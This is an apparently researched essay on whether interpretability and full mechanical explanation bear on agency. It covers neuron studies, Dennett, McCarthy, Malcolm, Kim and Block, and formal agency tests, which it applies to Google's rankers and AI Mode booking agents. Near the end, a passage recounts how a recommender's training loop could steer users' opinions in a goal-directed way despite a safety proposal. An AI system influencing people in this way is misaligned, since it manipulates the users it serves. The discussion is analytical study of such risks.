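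*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which came out of an Anthropic research programme, examines both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and John the Evangelist, the author of the fourth Gospel. The link is the name John, which the neuron adds to the output in both cases. In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

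They tested their account by switching neurons off and by moving the neurons' outputs to other layers, where the outputs mostly kept their meaning. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons tend to have related meanings, so a person could read them, but no single neuron holds the fact.

### Whether anyone will explain a whole network

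In response to Cammarata's essay, Jacob Hilton of ARC said that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. His figure and Cammarata's 90 percent measure different things. A label such as "adds the name John" describes what one neuron does, but researchers would still need to know how a large model's millions of neurons work together, as with the transistors in Jonas and Kording's chip.

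Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain one reason why neural networks are hard to understand as mechanisms. Even if researchers knew what every part of a network represented, some connections between the parts would be misleading. The parts share a limited number of channels, so two parts that never act together can have a large weight between them. Someone who read the network like a program would think that this connection did something. Turner and colleagues studied the problem in a one-layer transformer.

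Others remain hopeful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared the aim to an extremely accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and thought that recent breakthroughs had put researchers on the right track. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which cites the work on sparse circuits, disputes reports that this research programme is dead. It argues that full understanding is still worth pursuing because researchers who know the mechanism can more easily tell what is really going on.

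Two of the largest teams have nevertheless moved away from it. In December 2025, Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure its progress. A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had historically aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully. Much of Lindsey's argument is about urgency, since newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down and Anthropic needs to investigate cases of bad behaviour now. Urgency is a good reason to work on something else first, but it doesn't show that the original aim is impossible.

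A search company has some advantages over a laboratory that studies the largest language models, because its rankers can be much smaller and each produces a score that engineers can compare with signals they already understand, as Lu and colleagues did with BM25. However, most published results come from open models. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether Goodfire's methods work on models whose designs are secret. Outsiders don't know whether they work on DeepRank either.

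AI agents have made it much cheaper to describe neurons, but people may not be able to read the descriptions fast enough. A person who spent one minute on each pole of each neuron in Qwen3-32B would need about 27 years of full-time work, and Google might retrain a ranking model many times in that period. Unlike the xv6 proof, the claim that a neuron detects the Titanic can't be checked automatically. Researchers have to test it on more text, and they can never test it on all possible text.

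## Whether a complete mechanical explanation rules out agency

An agent is a system whose goals, together with the information it has, explain what it does, though philosophers disagree about what else an agent needs. A person can learn to explain everything the three-page search program does in an afternoon, but nobody can yet do the same for a large neural network. This difference in how well people understand the two systems doesn't establish that the search program is just a mechanism or that the network might be an agent.

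Two inferences lead people in this direction:

- Nobody can explain how this system works, so it is an agent.
- Someone can explain completely how this system works, so it is only a mechanism.

Neither is convincing when stated this bluntly, but milder versions are common. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes a 1948 report in which Alan Turing observed that whether people regard something as intelligent depends partly on their own state of mind. He wrote that if we can explain and predict its behaviour, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence".

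Not knowing a cause can also make people suspect an agent where there is none. When an oversized file brought down Cloudflare's network, its engineers at first suspected an attack.

Our inability to explain a system isn't enough to make it an agent, though. Forecasters can't predict the weather far ahead, but they don't conclude that it has goals. If a system that nobody can explain is an agent, it must be one because of some other property.

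### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways, or "stances", an opponent could use to try to predict a chess computer's next move.

| Stance | What the player works from | What can make the prediction fail |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | The state of the machine's parts and the laws of nature | Wrong facts or wrong sums |
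| Design | The program, and what each part is for | A breakdown |
| Intentional | The computer's goals and information, and the best move in the light of them | A breakdown, or a computer that plays badly |

The physical stance would work in principle, but tracing every current through the machine would take an enormous amount of work. The intentional stance takes much less because the player assumes more. The same person might use the intentional stance to play against the computer, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it.

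*Mechanism and Responsibility* (Dennett, 1973) gives a simpler example. Someone asks whether a desk calculator will give 108 as the product of 18 and 6. You do the multiplication on paper and say yes. But if the owner tells you that his wife designed it and is no mathematician, you have to study her blueprints. If he has just dropped it, you have to check whether it is broken. You have stopped assuming that the calculator is well designed or in working order, but you haven't assumed the opposite.

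In 1971 Dennett wrote that the best chess computers had become "too complex for even their own designers to view from the design stance". He was discussing how to predict a move during a game, not whether the designers understood their programs. A designer could know what every instruction did and still be unable to work through them all in time. In Creel's terms, such a designer understands the algorithm and the code, but not the run. In a 1973 paper, Dennett added that some programs had begun to improve themselves. This raises a different problem, because a program that changes itself may come to contain things that nobody has read.

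Dennett calls anything whose behaviour people can predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it an intentional system. He says that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone trying to explain or predict its behaviour, and he leaves aside whether it really has beliefs. On this definition, a chess computer might be an intentional system for its opponent but not for someone who can run a copy of its program on a faster computer. Whether something is an agent would then seem to depend on how little the observer knows about it.

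### Whether agency is a measure of our ignorance

The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that ascribing beliefs to a machine is most straightforward when people know its structure, as with thermostats and computer operating systems, but most useful when they know very little about its structure.

McCarthy attributed to a simple thermostat three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. Anyone can check these against the parts, since each belief corresponds to a state of the device. But McCarthy admitted that the thermostat is easy to understand without them. Attributing beliefs is more useful when a system is unfamiliar, but people then have fewer ways to check them.

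McCarthy also gave six reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program even when people have its complete code. It is useful to sort them by whether they depend on the observer's limits, though he didn't do so.

| Reason to ascribe beliefs | Would it matter to someone with full access and unlimited time? |
|---|---|
| People usually can't observe the program's current state directly | No |
| Simulating the program and its surroundings may be a billion times too slow | No |
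| Beliefs may be easier to understand than the code | No |
| Beliefs are often close to what the designer had in mind, which helps with debugging | Perhaps |
| Beliefs can support general statements that no finite number of simulations would establish | Yes |
| The difference between two programs may be best described as a difference in beliefs | Yes |

A simulation that runs a billion times slower than the real system would take 32 years to simulate one second. McCarthy gives the example of debugging an operating system that won't run someone's program. The system may "believe" that the user has no computer time left, or that the program has just run. An engineer can often test such guesses without knowing much about how the system works internally.

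McCarthy himself said that all six reasons came from limits on what people can find out and use. But the last two don't seem to disappear when those limits do. Consider a game in which two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Three programs play it:

- The look-ahead program follows every way the game could continue and chooses a move that guarantees a win. If there isn't one, it takes one stone.
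- The formula program divides the number of stones by four and takes the remainder, or one stone if there is no remainder.
- The table program looks up its move in a list with one entry for each pile of up to 21 stones.

All three programs always make the same moves. With seven stones, they take three and leave four. The opponent then has to leave one, two or three, and the program takes the rest.

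Even someone who has read all three programs can learn something from the statement that they play to win. It describes what they have in common, although they work in different ways, and it is enough to predict their move with seven stones. With eight stones, however, every move loses against a good opponent, so the goal doesn't favour any move, and only someone who knows the design can predict that the programs will take one stone.

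In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993) noted that people sometimes explain an animal's behaviour by its goals because they don't know the chemistry. He proposed a better justification, the unity condition, under which explaining behaviour by goals is legitimate when it brings together cases that otherwise have nothing in common.

Suppose a sea animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. We can describe every case by the chemical and the movement, without saying that the animal wants food. Another animal responds to many different sights and smells with many different movements, and their common feature is that each is likely to get it food. An observer who knows this can predict that the animal will go after a rabbit somehow. That prediction would still be useful even if chemists could explain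 every episode separately.

Bennett thinks thermostats fail this condition, and the stones programs probably fail it too. The rule "Leave a multiple of four if you can, and otherwise take one" covers all their moves without mentioning winning. Nobody has a comparably short rule for good chess moves, so there is a much stronger case that a chess program has a goal. Bennett accepts that this makes agency a matter of degree, and that it depends partly on which patterns interest us, though it doesn't depend on how little we know.

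Being unable to predict a system from its parts gives people a reason to try the intentional stance, but whether the stance works depends on the system itself. We can't predict the weather from the position of every molecule, for example, but Dennett points out that forecasters would make no progress by wondering what clever move "the wise old West Wind" will make next.

### Knowing how a program works without knowing its next move

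In an online discussion, one participant said that we tend to stop taking the intentional stance towards a system as we come to understand it. Another asked whether that was true even when the system had more computing power than we do, and said they still took the intentional stance towards chess programs that use Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores many continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. They understood these programs but couldn't compute what the programs would do.

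Both experiences make sense, because understanding an algorithm is different from being able to compute its output. The look-ahead program for the stones game takes one sentence to explain. But from a pile of 21 stones the game can continue in 223,317 ways, and following them at one per second would take 62 hours. Someone who knows that the program plays to win, and that a player who faces a multiple of four stones can't force a win, can predict at once that it will take one stone and leave 20.

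Attributing a goal to the program was useful here even though the person already understood how it worked. It becomes much less useful once they notice the formula, because they can then predict the program's moves by dividing by four, without thinking about winning. The intentional stance becomes less useful when understanding a program gives people an easier way to predict it. Reading the code of a strong chess program doesn't give them an easier way to predict its moves.

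The intentional stance has its own limits with strong programs. As Dennett acknowledges, a player who is worse than the computer at finding the best move will often predict the wrong one. A beginner may have no idea what a strong program will do next but still be sure that it will win.

McCarthy imagined a world in which nobody lacks any facts. It is based on Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their eight neighbours are on. Patterns of cells in Life can act as computers and copy themselves. The inhabitants of McCarthy's world are robots made of such patterns, and they know the rule and the starting state of their whole world.

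These robots still couldn't predict each other by simulation, because a simulation inside the world always runs more slowly than the world. No faster method could work for every pattern either, because a robot could use it to predict its own next action and then do something else, much as program D did in the proof about halting. McCarthy thought that a successful robot would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the others, though he said he had no idea how to prove it. If he was right, anyone living in a world would still need the intentional stance, even if they knew all of its physics and history.

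### Malcolm's case against purposes

So far, the people who used both kinds of explanation have assumed that the two are compatible. The philosopher Norman Malcolm argued in *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968) that they aren't. He defined mechanism as the view that a theory of the nervous system could explain and predict all human movements except those caused by outside forces.

His example is a man who climbs a ladder because the wind has blown his hat onto a roof. The argument goes roughly like this:

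1. If mechanism is true, the state of the man's nervous system was sufficient for his movements on the ladder. The theory doesn't mention his purposes.
2. He would therefore have moved in exactly the same way if he hadn't intended to get his hat.
3. An intention causes a movement only if the movement wouldn't have happened without it.
4. So his intention didn't cause his movements, and the same is true of every other intention.
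5. Intentions are so closely tied to behaviour that a creature whose intentions never affected what it did would have no intentions.
6. So if mechanism is true, nobody has any intentions.

Malcolm inferred from this that anyone who asserts that mechanism is true provides a counterexample to it, because asserting something is an intentional act. He compared this with a man who says that he is unconscious. Other people can say without absurdity that the man is unconscious, but nobody could consistently assert mechanism. Malcolm didn't think this proved mechanism false.

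*Malcolm's Argument*, a course page from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, extends the reasoning to machines. The argument is that all machine behaviour has a mechanical explanation, and a mechanical explanation rules out a purposive one, so no machine acts autonomously. If this were sound, it would rule out autonomy for every search engine and neural network, even those whose behaviour nobody had yet explained mechanically.

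The weak point is step 2, because a cause can be sufficient for an effect even if the effect would not have happened without it. In the look-ahead program, one line defines winning as taking the last stone. With seven stones, the code and the state of the machine are sufficient for the program to take three. But if a programmer changes that line so that whoever takes the last stone loses, the program will take two and leave five. So it is false that the program would have taken three whatever its goal.

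Malcolm considered a similar reply, that if the man's intention is just a state of his brain, then without the intention the brain state would have been missing too, and he wouldn't have climbed. Malcolm answered that nobody could discover that an intention was located in the brain, and that it seemed hopelessly hard to treat having an intention and being in a neural state as one property. But the reply still works on a weaker assumption, that the man's intentions couldn't have been different while everything physical stayed the same.

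Malcolm also argued that explanations by purposes can't rest on explanations by nerves. He thought it was true by definition that a man who wants his hat and believes he must climb to get it will climb, if nothing stands in the way. If he doesn't climb, he doesn't really want it. Laws about nerves have to be discovered and could have turned out differently, so a truth by definition can't depend on them.

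That may be right about the general principle, but the particular case is different. A sorted list is in order by definition, yet whether a particular list is sorted depends on what a program did to it. Similarly, whether this man wants his hat could depend on his brain.

Malcolm himself admitted in a postscript that he hadn't really proved the two kinds of explanation incompatible. He also noticed that sounds tend to stop seeming like speech when we think of them as effects of nerves, especially if we imagine a technician controlling them, but he said this might come from a misleading picture.

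### Dennett's reply to Malcolm

Dennett tried to explain why a mechanical explanation seems to rule out agency. Suppose a man appears to kick someone deliberately, and a doctor shows that an epileptic discharge made his leg muscles contract. We stop looking for his reasons. Or suppose a man never says the word "father". A psychoanalyst suspects hidden hatred and a neighbour suspects a bet, but then a surgeon finds a tiny lesion in the speech centre of the man's brain. The lesion seems to rule out both other explanations.

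In these cases, however, the cause bypasses everything the man perceives, believes and wants. People also tend to look for physical explanations when something has gone wrong, so they come to associate them with failure. If a stray particle makes the look-ahead program take one stone instead of three, the program's goal doesn't explain the move. But when the program works normally, the mechanical explanation includes the line of code that defines winning.

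Dennett applies the same idea to argument, holding that a person whose behaviour has causes can still respond to reasons, even though it seems that nobody can argue with a chain of causes. Presenting an argument makes the air vibrate, moves eardrums and has complicated effects in the brain, so it can change the chain of causes that leads a person to act. The person might therefore have acted differently if someone had argued with them first. Similarly, the calculator's answer of 108 is correct even though the calculator had to give it.

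He does think that some mechanical explanations rule out purposes. One example is the wasp *Sphex*, which paralyses a cricket as food for its young. It drags the cricket to the edge of its burrow, goes inside to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back to the edge and checks again. In one experiment this happened forty times. The behaviour stops looking thoughtful once someone sees how rigid it is.

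Dennett accepts that any finite mechanism is like the wasp to some extent, because its responses will always fail in some situations. Its designers can fix any one of these failures, but never all of them. He concludes only that people are imperfectly rational, which was already known. A short explanation of a knee jerk rules out a purpose, but he thinks it would be wrong to conclude the same from "twenty volumes of fine print" about how someone's behaviour works.

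A system isn't an agent just because a complete explanation of it would be long. A complete account of a thunderstorm would fill many more than twenty volumes, but a thunderstorm isn't an agent. An account of an agent presumably has to describe how the system takes in information and uses it to choose what to do.

Malcolm's argument also worries people because it seems to threaten moral responsibility. Dennett separates moral responsibility from prediction. A hunter may predict a tiger's movements from what it perceives and wants without treating it as part of the moral community, and someone who takes apart a chess computer does nothing monstrous. Calling a program an agent in this limited sense doesn't imply that it is conscious or that anyone owes it anything.

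### Two sufficient causes for one event

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim returned to Malcolm's question in *Mechanism, Purpose, and Explanatory Exclusion* (1989), defending the principle that no event can have more than one complete and independent explanation. According to Kim, an action can have both a mechanical and a purposive explanation only if at least one of them is incomplete or depends on the other.

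Kim later developed a related argument about causes, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* illustrates with a woman called Jennie who eats a peach:

1. Jennie's movements have a sufficient physical cause.
2. An event can't have more than one sufficient cause at the same time, leaving aside unusual cases such as two bullets that hit a target together.
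3. So if Jennie's desire for the peach is distinct from the physical cause, it doesn't cause her movements.

The argument opposes a popular view in the philosophy of mind, on which mental causes are distinct from physical ones but depend on them completely. Defenders of this view usually answer that step 2 is plausible only for independent causes, such as two bullets hitting the same target. Either bullet could have hit without the other, so it would be an incredible coincidence if they arrived together every time. A desire and the brain state it depends on can't occur separately in that way, so it is no coincidence that they occur together.

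The argument also seems to prove too much, since it would rule out ordinary causes as well as agency. In the earlier example of an overloaded server, a queue of 150 requests kept the service from recovering, although the states of the server's transistors were sufficient for everything it did. If a sufficient cause at a lower level ruled out causes at higher levels, the queue would not have prevented recovery, and engineers would have been wrong to shorten it.

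Someone who accepts step 2 can reply that the queue isn't a distinct cause, because it is nothing more than an arrangement of those transistor states. That reply is reasonable, but it would also keep the argument from excluding the goal of the look-ahead program, which is a line of code stored in the same transistors. It is harder to say whether the reply would work for human desires, since philosophers disagree about whether a desire is nothing more than a brain state. For ordinary programs, the exclusion argument gives little reason to deny that goals explain behaviour.

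### A machine that looks up every reply

The failure of these arguments doesn't show that inner workings are irrelevant. Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that talks as sensibly as a person and is completely unintelligent. It works like this:

1. A team of programmers lists every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. English has a finite number of words and people can type only so fast, so the list is finite. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might imagine how Block's Aunt Bertha would answer.
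2. A judge types a sentence. The machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence.
3. The judge replies, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences. It picks one and types the fourth, and so on.

The machine has a sensible answer to anything the judge might type, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of it and put it on the list. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

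He compares the machine to Jones, who appears to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves and plays them against the other. People who find this out stop thinking he is a genius, although every move he played was excellent.

Block argues that if engineers build a machine that can learn and solve problems, its intelligence will be its own, even though programmers wrote its program. It may produce answers that none of them thought of. He also doesn't require a machine to work as people do. He would call Martians intelligent even if they processed information quite differently, and he rules out only certain processes, such as looking up stored replies.

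Nobody could build Block's machine, because its table would be far too large to store. If a judge could choose among only 1,000 sentences at each turn, there would be 10⁹⁰ possible sequences after 30 turns. The machine can still refute the definition Block was attacking, on which the ability to reply sensibly to anything is enough for intelligence, because a counterexample to a definition can be imaginary. But a real machine that talks sensibly for an hour about whatever people choose can't be using a complete table, so its behaviour is still good evidence that something more interesting than lookup is happening inside.

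People who see how Block's machine works stop thinking it is intelligent because of the particular mechanism they find. The machine was just as unintelligent before anyone opened it, so explaining it did not turn an agent into a mechanism. If they had found a program that learned and solved problems, they would also have had a mechanical explanation, but no reason to change their minds.

Block was writing about intelligence, but a similar difference exists between programs that have a goal and programs that only serve someone else's. People can easily give a thing a purpose. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) discusses Dennett's example of someone who buys an old iron to use as a doorstop. The iron now has a purpose its makers never intended, but it doesn't pursue it.

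The table program for the stones game is a less obvious case. It makes the same moves as the look-ahead program, so an opponent can predict both by assuming they want to win. To make the look-ahead program play the version in which whoever takes the last stone loses, a programmer has to change only the line that defines winning, and the program computes its new moves. The table has no such line, so the programmer has to work out the new moves and change 15 of its 21 entries. The goal belongs to the look-ahead program in a way it doesn't belong to the table, whether or not the opponent has read either program. Some formal tests for agents rely on differences of this kind.

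## Whether a search engine is an agent

A website owner who says that Google wants long pages could be talking about the ranking formula, the company or both. Computer scientists have proposed formal accounts of when it makes sense to talk about a system's goals, and under these accounts the answer differs from one part of a search engine to another.

### Comparing predictions

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. An observer watches a system make choices and compares two kinds of model. A device model gives the outputs directly as a function of the inputs, such as "if the room is cold, turn on the heating". An agent model is based on a goal and predicts that the system will choose whatever best achieves it, allowing for some mistakes. The observer starts by treating agent and device as equally likely, then favours whichever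 gave the actual choices a higher probability.

Imagine a system that makes ten choices between two options. The agent model gives each actual choice a probability of 0.9, and the device model gives each one 0.5, like a coin toss. The odds in favour of an agent are

(0.9 / 0.5)¹⁰ = 1.8¹⁰ ≈ 357 to 1.

If the observer's device model also gives each choice a probability of 0.9, the odds fall to 1 to 1 even though the system's behavior is the same, so the verdict depends on which models the observer allows.

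Inventing a device model after the event to fit what happened doesn't help much, because the method averages over all the device models the observer allowed beforehand. If the model that fits was one of 1,000 equally likely models and the other 999 were coin tosses, the odds are still about 263 to 1.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent model had one balloon as its goal. The device models reacted only to what was in front of the triangle and to its last move. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, a device model predicted its moves better. The rule "turn right at a wall" predicted moves that an observer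 might otherwise explain as a desire to avoid walls.

For a ranking formula, the result depends on what the observer knows. An outsider who can predict the order of two pages no better than a coin toss, but guesses that the more useful page will come first, might get the 357 to 1 above. An engineer with the formula can predict every choice with certainty, so the same ten choices give the engineer odds of about 3 to 1 in favour of a device, and 100 such choices give more than 37,000 to 1.

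This is the worry from the previous section, that agency might just measure the observer's ignorance. Orseau and colleagues accept it and call their probability subjective. But in one version of their method, every extra bit in a device's description halves its starting probability. An exact copy of a 130-megabyte ranking network would then start with such a low probability that it would take about seven billion choices to become more probable than a short goal that gave each choice a probability of 0.9. Until then, even someone who had all the weights could find the goal the better explanation.

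### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. It objects that Orseau's method considers only what a system actually does, so a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe might seem to want to stop the water. The rock does not meet the paper's definition because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

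The paper's example is a mouse on the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right 90 percent of the time. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended only 75 percent of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way.

1. If the mouse aims right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it aims left, the probability is 0.30.
2. An experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips the wrong way 75 percent of the time. Aiming left now gives 0.70.
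3. The experimenter gives the mouse time to learn about the change. If it starts to aim left, it passes the test.

Similar experiments can separate a goal from a means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops caring where it ends up. But it still responds to changes in where the cheese is, even if getting the cheese leads to nothing else in the model, so the cheese is the goal.

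A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they say that a program trained by trial and error is usually not an agent once training has stopped, although the training process is.

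The stones game from the previous section is a harder case. If the button for taking one stone started to take two, neither the look-ahead program nor the table would detect the change. But if someone corrected the line of the look-ahead program that describes the buttons, the program would work out new moves by itself, while the table would need new entries. Whether the look-ahead program passes depends on whether correcting that line counts as informing the program or redesigning it, which isn't obvious.

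### Measuring goal-directedness

Kenton's test gives a yes-or-no answer, which can depend on how someone draws the model. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) shows that the test finds an agent in one version of a mouse model but not in another that is essentially the same. The paper proposes a score instead.

In their example, a mouse sees the cheese and moves towards it 80 percent of the time. They consider a model of a cheese-seeking mouse at every level of skill, each as random as that level allows, and pick the one that predicts the real mouse best. The score is how much better it does than a coin toss, measured in natural logarithms:

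0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

The same formula can be applied to an invented ranker that chooses which of two pages to put first. It picks the page with more clicks 90 percent of the time and the more useful page 60 percent of the time, which gives it a score of 0.37 for clicks and 0.02 for usefulness. Someone who measured only usefulness would think it had hardly any goal. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a low score may just mean that the tester measured the wrong thing. Conversely, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation can get the maximum score for the goal of producing its own outputs, so they think scoring a language model on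 the text it writes would be uninformative.

Easy goals also give lower scores. In a simulated walk along a cliff, the score of the best route roughly halved when the goal was extended from one square to four along each edge. More routes did well with the larger goal, so doing well was weaker evidence of a purpose.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises this measure on conceptual and technical grounds and concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively.

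### Frames of reference

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about agency as a whole. It starts from a common definition with four conditions and argues that an observer has to make a choice before checking each one. It calls the set of four choices a reference frame. The examples from search are this report's own.

| Condition | What the observer has to choose | Example from search |
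|---|---|---|
| The system has a boundary | What belongs to it | The ranking program alone, or with its retraining |
| It is the source of its actions | Which causes to include | Whether the ranker or the searcher picks the page that the searcher reads |
| It has a goal | What counts as a meaningful goal | "Show useful pages" or "print these ten links" |
| It adapts | Which changes in behaviour count | Different results for a new query, or a new formula |

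Without some rule for which goals are meaningful, everything has a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, and they argue for this philosophically, without a formal proof. "Arbitrary" seems too strong, because agency can depend on a frame of reference without depending on how much the observer knows. A train passenger's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but someone on the platform and someone in the next seat can each work out what the other would measure, so their measurements don't differ because of ignorance. Similarly, two people who agree on a system's boundary and on what to change around it should get the same result from Kenton's experiment, even if only one of them has read the code. They could still disagree if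 they used Orseau's method, because they know different things.

None of these accounts requires looking inside the system. Orseau's requires only a record of inputs and outputs. Kenton's requires experiments on the system's surroundings and a way for the system to learn about the changes. MacDermott's requires the system's choices and the ability to try other behaviour in the same environment, so an outsider with only a log of Google's results couldn't calculate the score. Abel and colleagues offer no test.

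MacDermott and colleagues suggest that researchers who could reverse-engineer a network might learn which goals to measure and get answers that hold up better in new situations. But a system that passes Kenton's test would still pass after someone read its code.

### Four candidates

The table applies the three tests to a ranking formula, a learned ranker, a whole company and a search product that acts for its users.

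| | Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | MacDermott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking formula | Device, for anyone who has the formula | Not an agent | Can score high if it ranks well |
| Ranker with regular retraining on clicks | Depends on whether the observer can model the training | Agent, if retraining responds to the effects of its rankings | Can score higher for clicks than for usefulness |
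| The company, with its engineers and experiments | Agent, for almost any observer | Agent | Depends on the goal measured |
| Search product that plans and acts | Agent, for most users | Agent, if it changes its plan when an action stops working | High if it usually does what the user asked |

Kenton's test separates them most clearly. If a browser update reversed the order of search results, the link a search engine ranks first would appear at the bottom of the screen. A fixed formula would keep ranking pages the same way, so people would see the worst pages first.

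A ranker that learns from clicks might do better. Suppose there are only two pages, and everyone looks at the top of the screen while half also look at the bottom. Of the people who see page A, 40 percent click on it, compared with 20 percent for page B.

| | Clicks per 100 searches before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Ranker puts A first | 50 | 40 |
| Ranker puts B first | 40 | 50 |

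If the training process tries both orders and keeps the one with more clicks, it will switch to putting B first, which returns A to the top of the screen. The ranker and its training process together then pass the test, with clicks as the goal. Retraining alone isn't enough to pass. If engineers trained the ranker only on paid raters' judgements of individual pages, the update would change neither the judgements nor the ranking. Google retrains RankBrain to keep up with new events, but that doesn't show that RankBrain responds to the effects of its own rankings.

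Kenton and colleagues found an unwelcome case of adaptation in a published safety proposal. Researchers had worried that recommendation systems might push people towards extreme views, because extreme views make clicks easier to predict. Under the proposal, the system would maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks, so it would gain nothing by changing anyone's opinions. But if engineers fit that model to past clicks, it will reflect how earlier recommendations affected people. If people started to react differently, the model would change, and so would the recommendations. The system and its training process, taken together, would therefore be influencing people in a goal-directed way, which the proposal's original diagram seemed to rule out.

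A company is much easier to classify as an agent, and Kenton and colleagues use a firm that sets prices as one of their main examples. Google's engineers would notice the reversed results from experiments or complaints and fix the problem. The company's goal is harder to identify, because it might value useful results for their own sake or only as a way to make money. To find out, someone would have to test whether Google still tried to improve its results if better results stopped affecting its income, and no outsider can run that experiment.

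### What Google's search agents could do by late 2026

Google has used the word "agent" for parts of Search since May 2026. Its *A new era for AI Search* describes information agents that work in the background around the clock. Someone looking for an apartment can list their requirements, and the agent scans the web and sends a message when a listing fits. 9to5Google's *Google AI Mode starts rolling out Search agents* (2026) reported in June that Google had begun releasing these agents to AI Ultra subscribers.

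Other features act outside Google. According to PPC Land (2026), AI Mode began calling local businesses in the United States in July 2025 to check prices and availability, and by that November Google was offering agentic booking for restaurants, events and appointments across the country. In the May 2026 announcement, many bookings still ended with a link the user had to follow. *Google AI Mode completes hotel bookings with 10 partners in US rollout* (Rijo, 2026) reports that AI Mode started to complete hotel bookings itself that August.

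In November, *Google AI Mode With Home Services Booking Integration* (Schwartz, 2026) described new booking buttons for home services. Two weeks later, *Google Hotel Search Listings With Continue On Google To Book* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that ordinary hotel results seemed to be getting a button that led to AI Mode's booking process.

Some search features require very little agency. Google's *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search* explains that a user can ask AI Mode to track the price of a flight, confirm the request and get an email if the price changes. Understanding the request takes a language model, but the alert itself is about as complicated as a thermostat.

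A better candidate is the booking system in Google's example, where a user wants a private karaoke room for six on a Friday night, with food served late. If a booking form started recording every reservation a week late, a fixed script would keep booking the wrong Friday. A system that checked the date on the confirmation and then requested a date a week earlier would pass Kenton's test. Google's May announcement lists the tasks but not what the system does when an action stops working as expected, so it doesn't show whether the system would pass.

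If the product did correct the date, its language model's weights wouldn't need to change, because the confirmation would become part of the model's input. Someone could describe the model as a fixed function from all its input so far to its next action, and say that it hadn't adapted. Someone else could say that it adapted, because it changed its action after the first one failed. Both descriptions would be accurate. They differ in which changes count as adaptation, which is one of the choices in Abel's reference frame. The second description is more useful to a person who wants to know whether they will get a room on the right Friday.

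### Where the boundary goes

A formula can fail the test while the company that maintains it passes, because the formula is one part of the company. A thermostat is likewise one part of a process that includes its designers. Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

The best boundary depends partly on how far ahead someone wants to predict. A website owner who wants to know tomorrow's ranking should think about the formula, which probably won't change much by then. An owner who wants to know whether a trick for ranking higher will still work in two years should think about what Google is trying to achieve. The content farms treated Google's ranking as a mechanism and exploited it for a time, but then the company developed new signals to deal with them.

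The number of agents also depends on where the boundaries are drawn. In a common type of learning program, one part chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. By Kenton and colleagues' method, a detailed model of such a program has two agents with different goals, while a coarser model has one. Google's ranking teams could count as several agents or as parts of one. The product's boundaries are also shifting because, as Haynes concluded, ordinary search and AI Mode are merging.

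The choice of what to record can also change the apparent goal. If a model leaves out a system's real goal but includes something that leads to it, Kenton's method labels that step as the goal. An experimenter who recorded clicks but not income might therefore conclude that a search company wanted clicks for their own sake.

### Technology rather than agent

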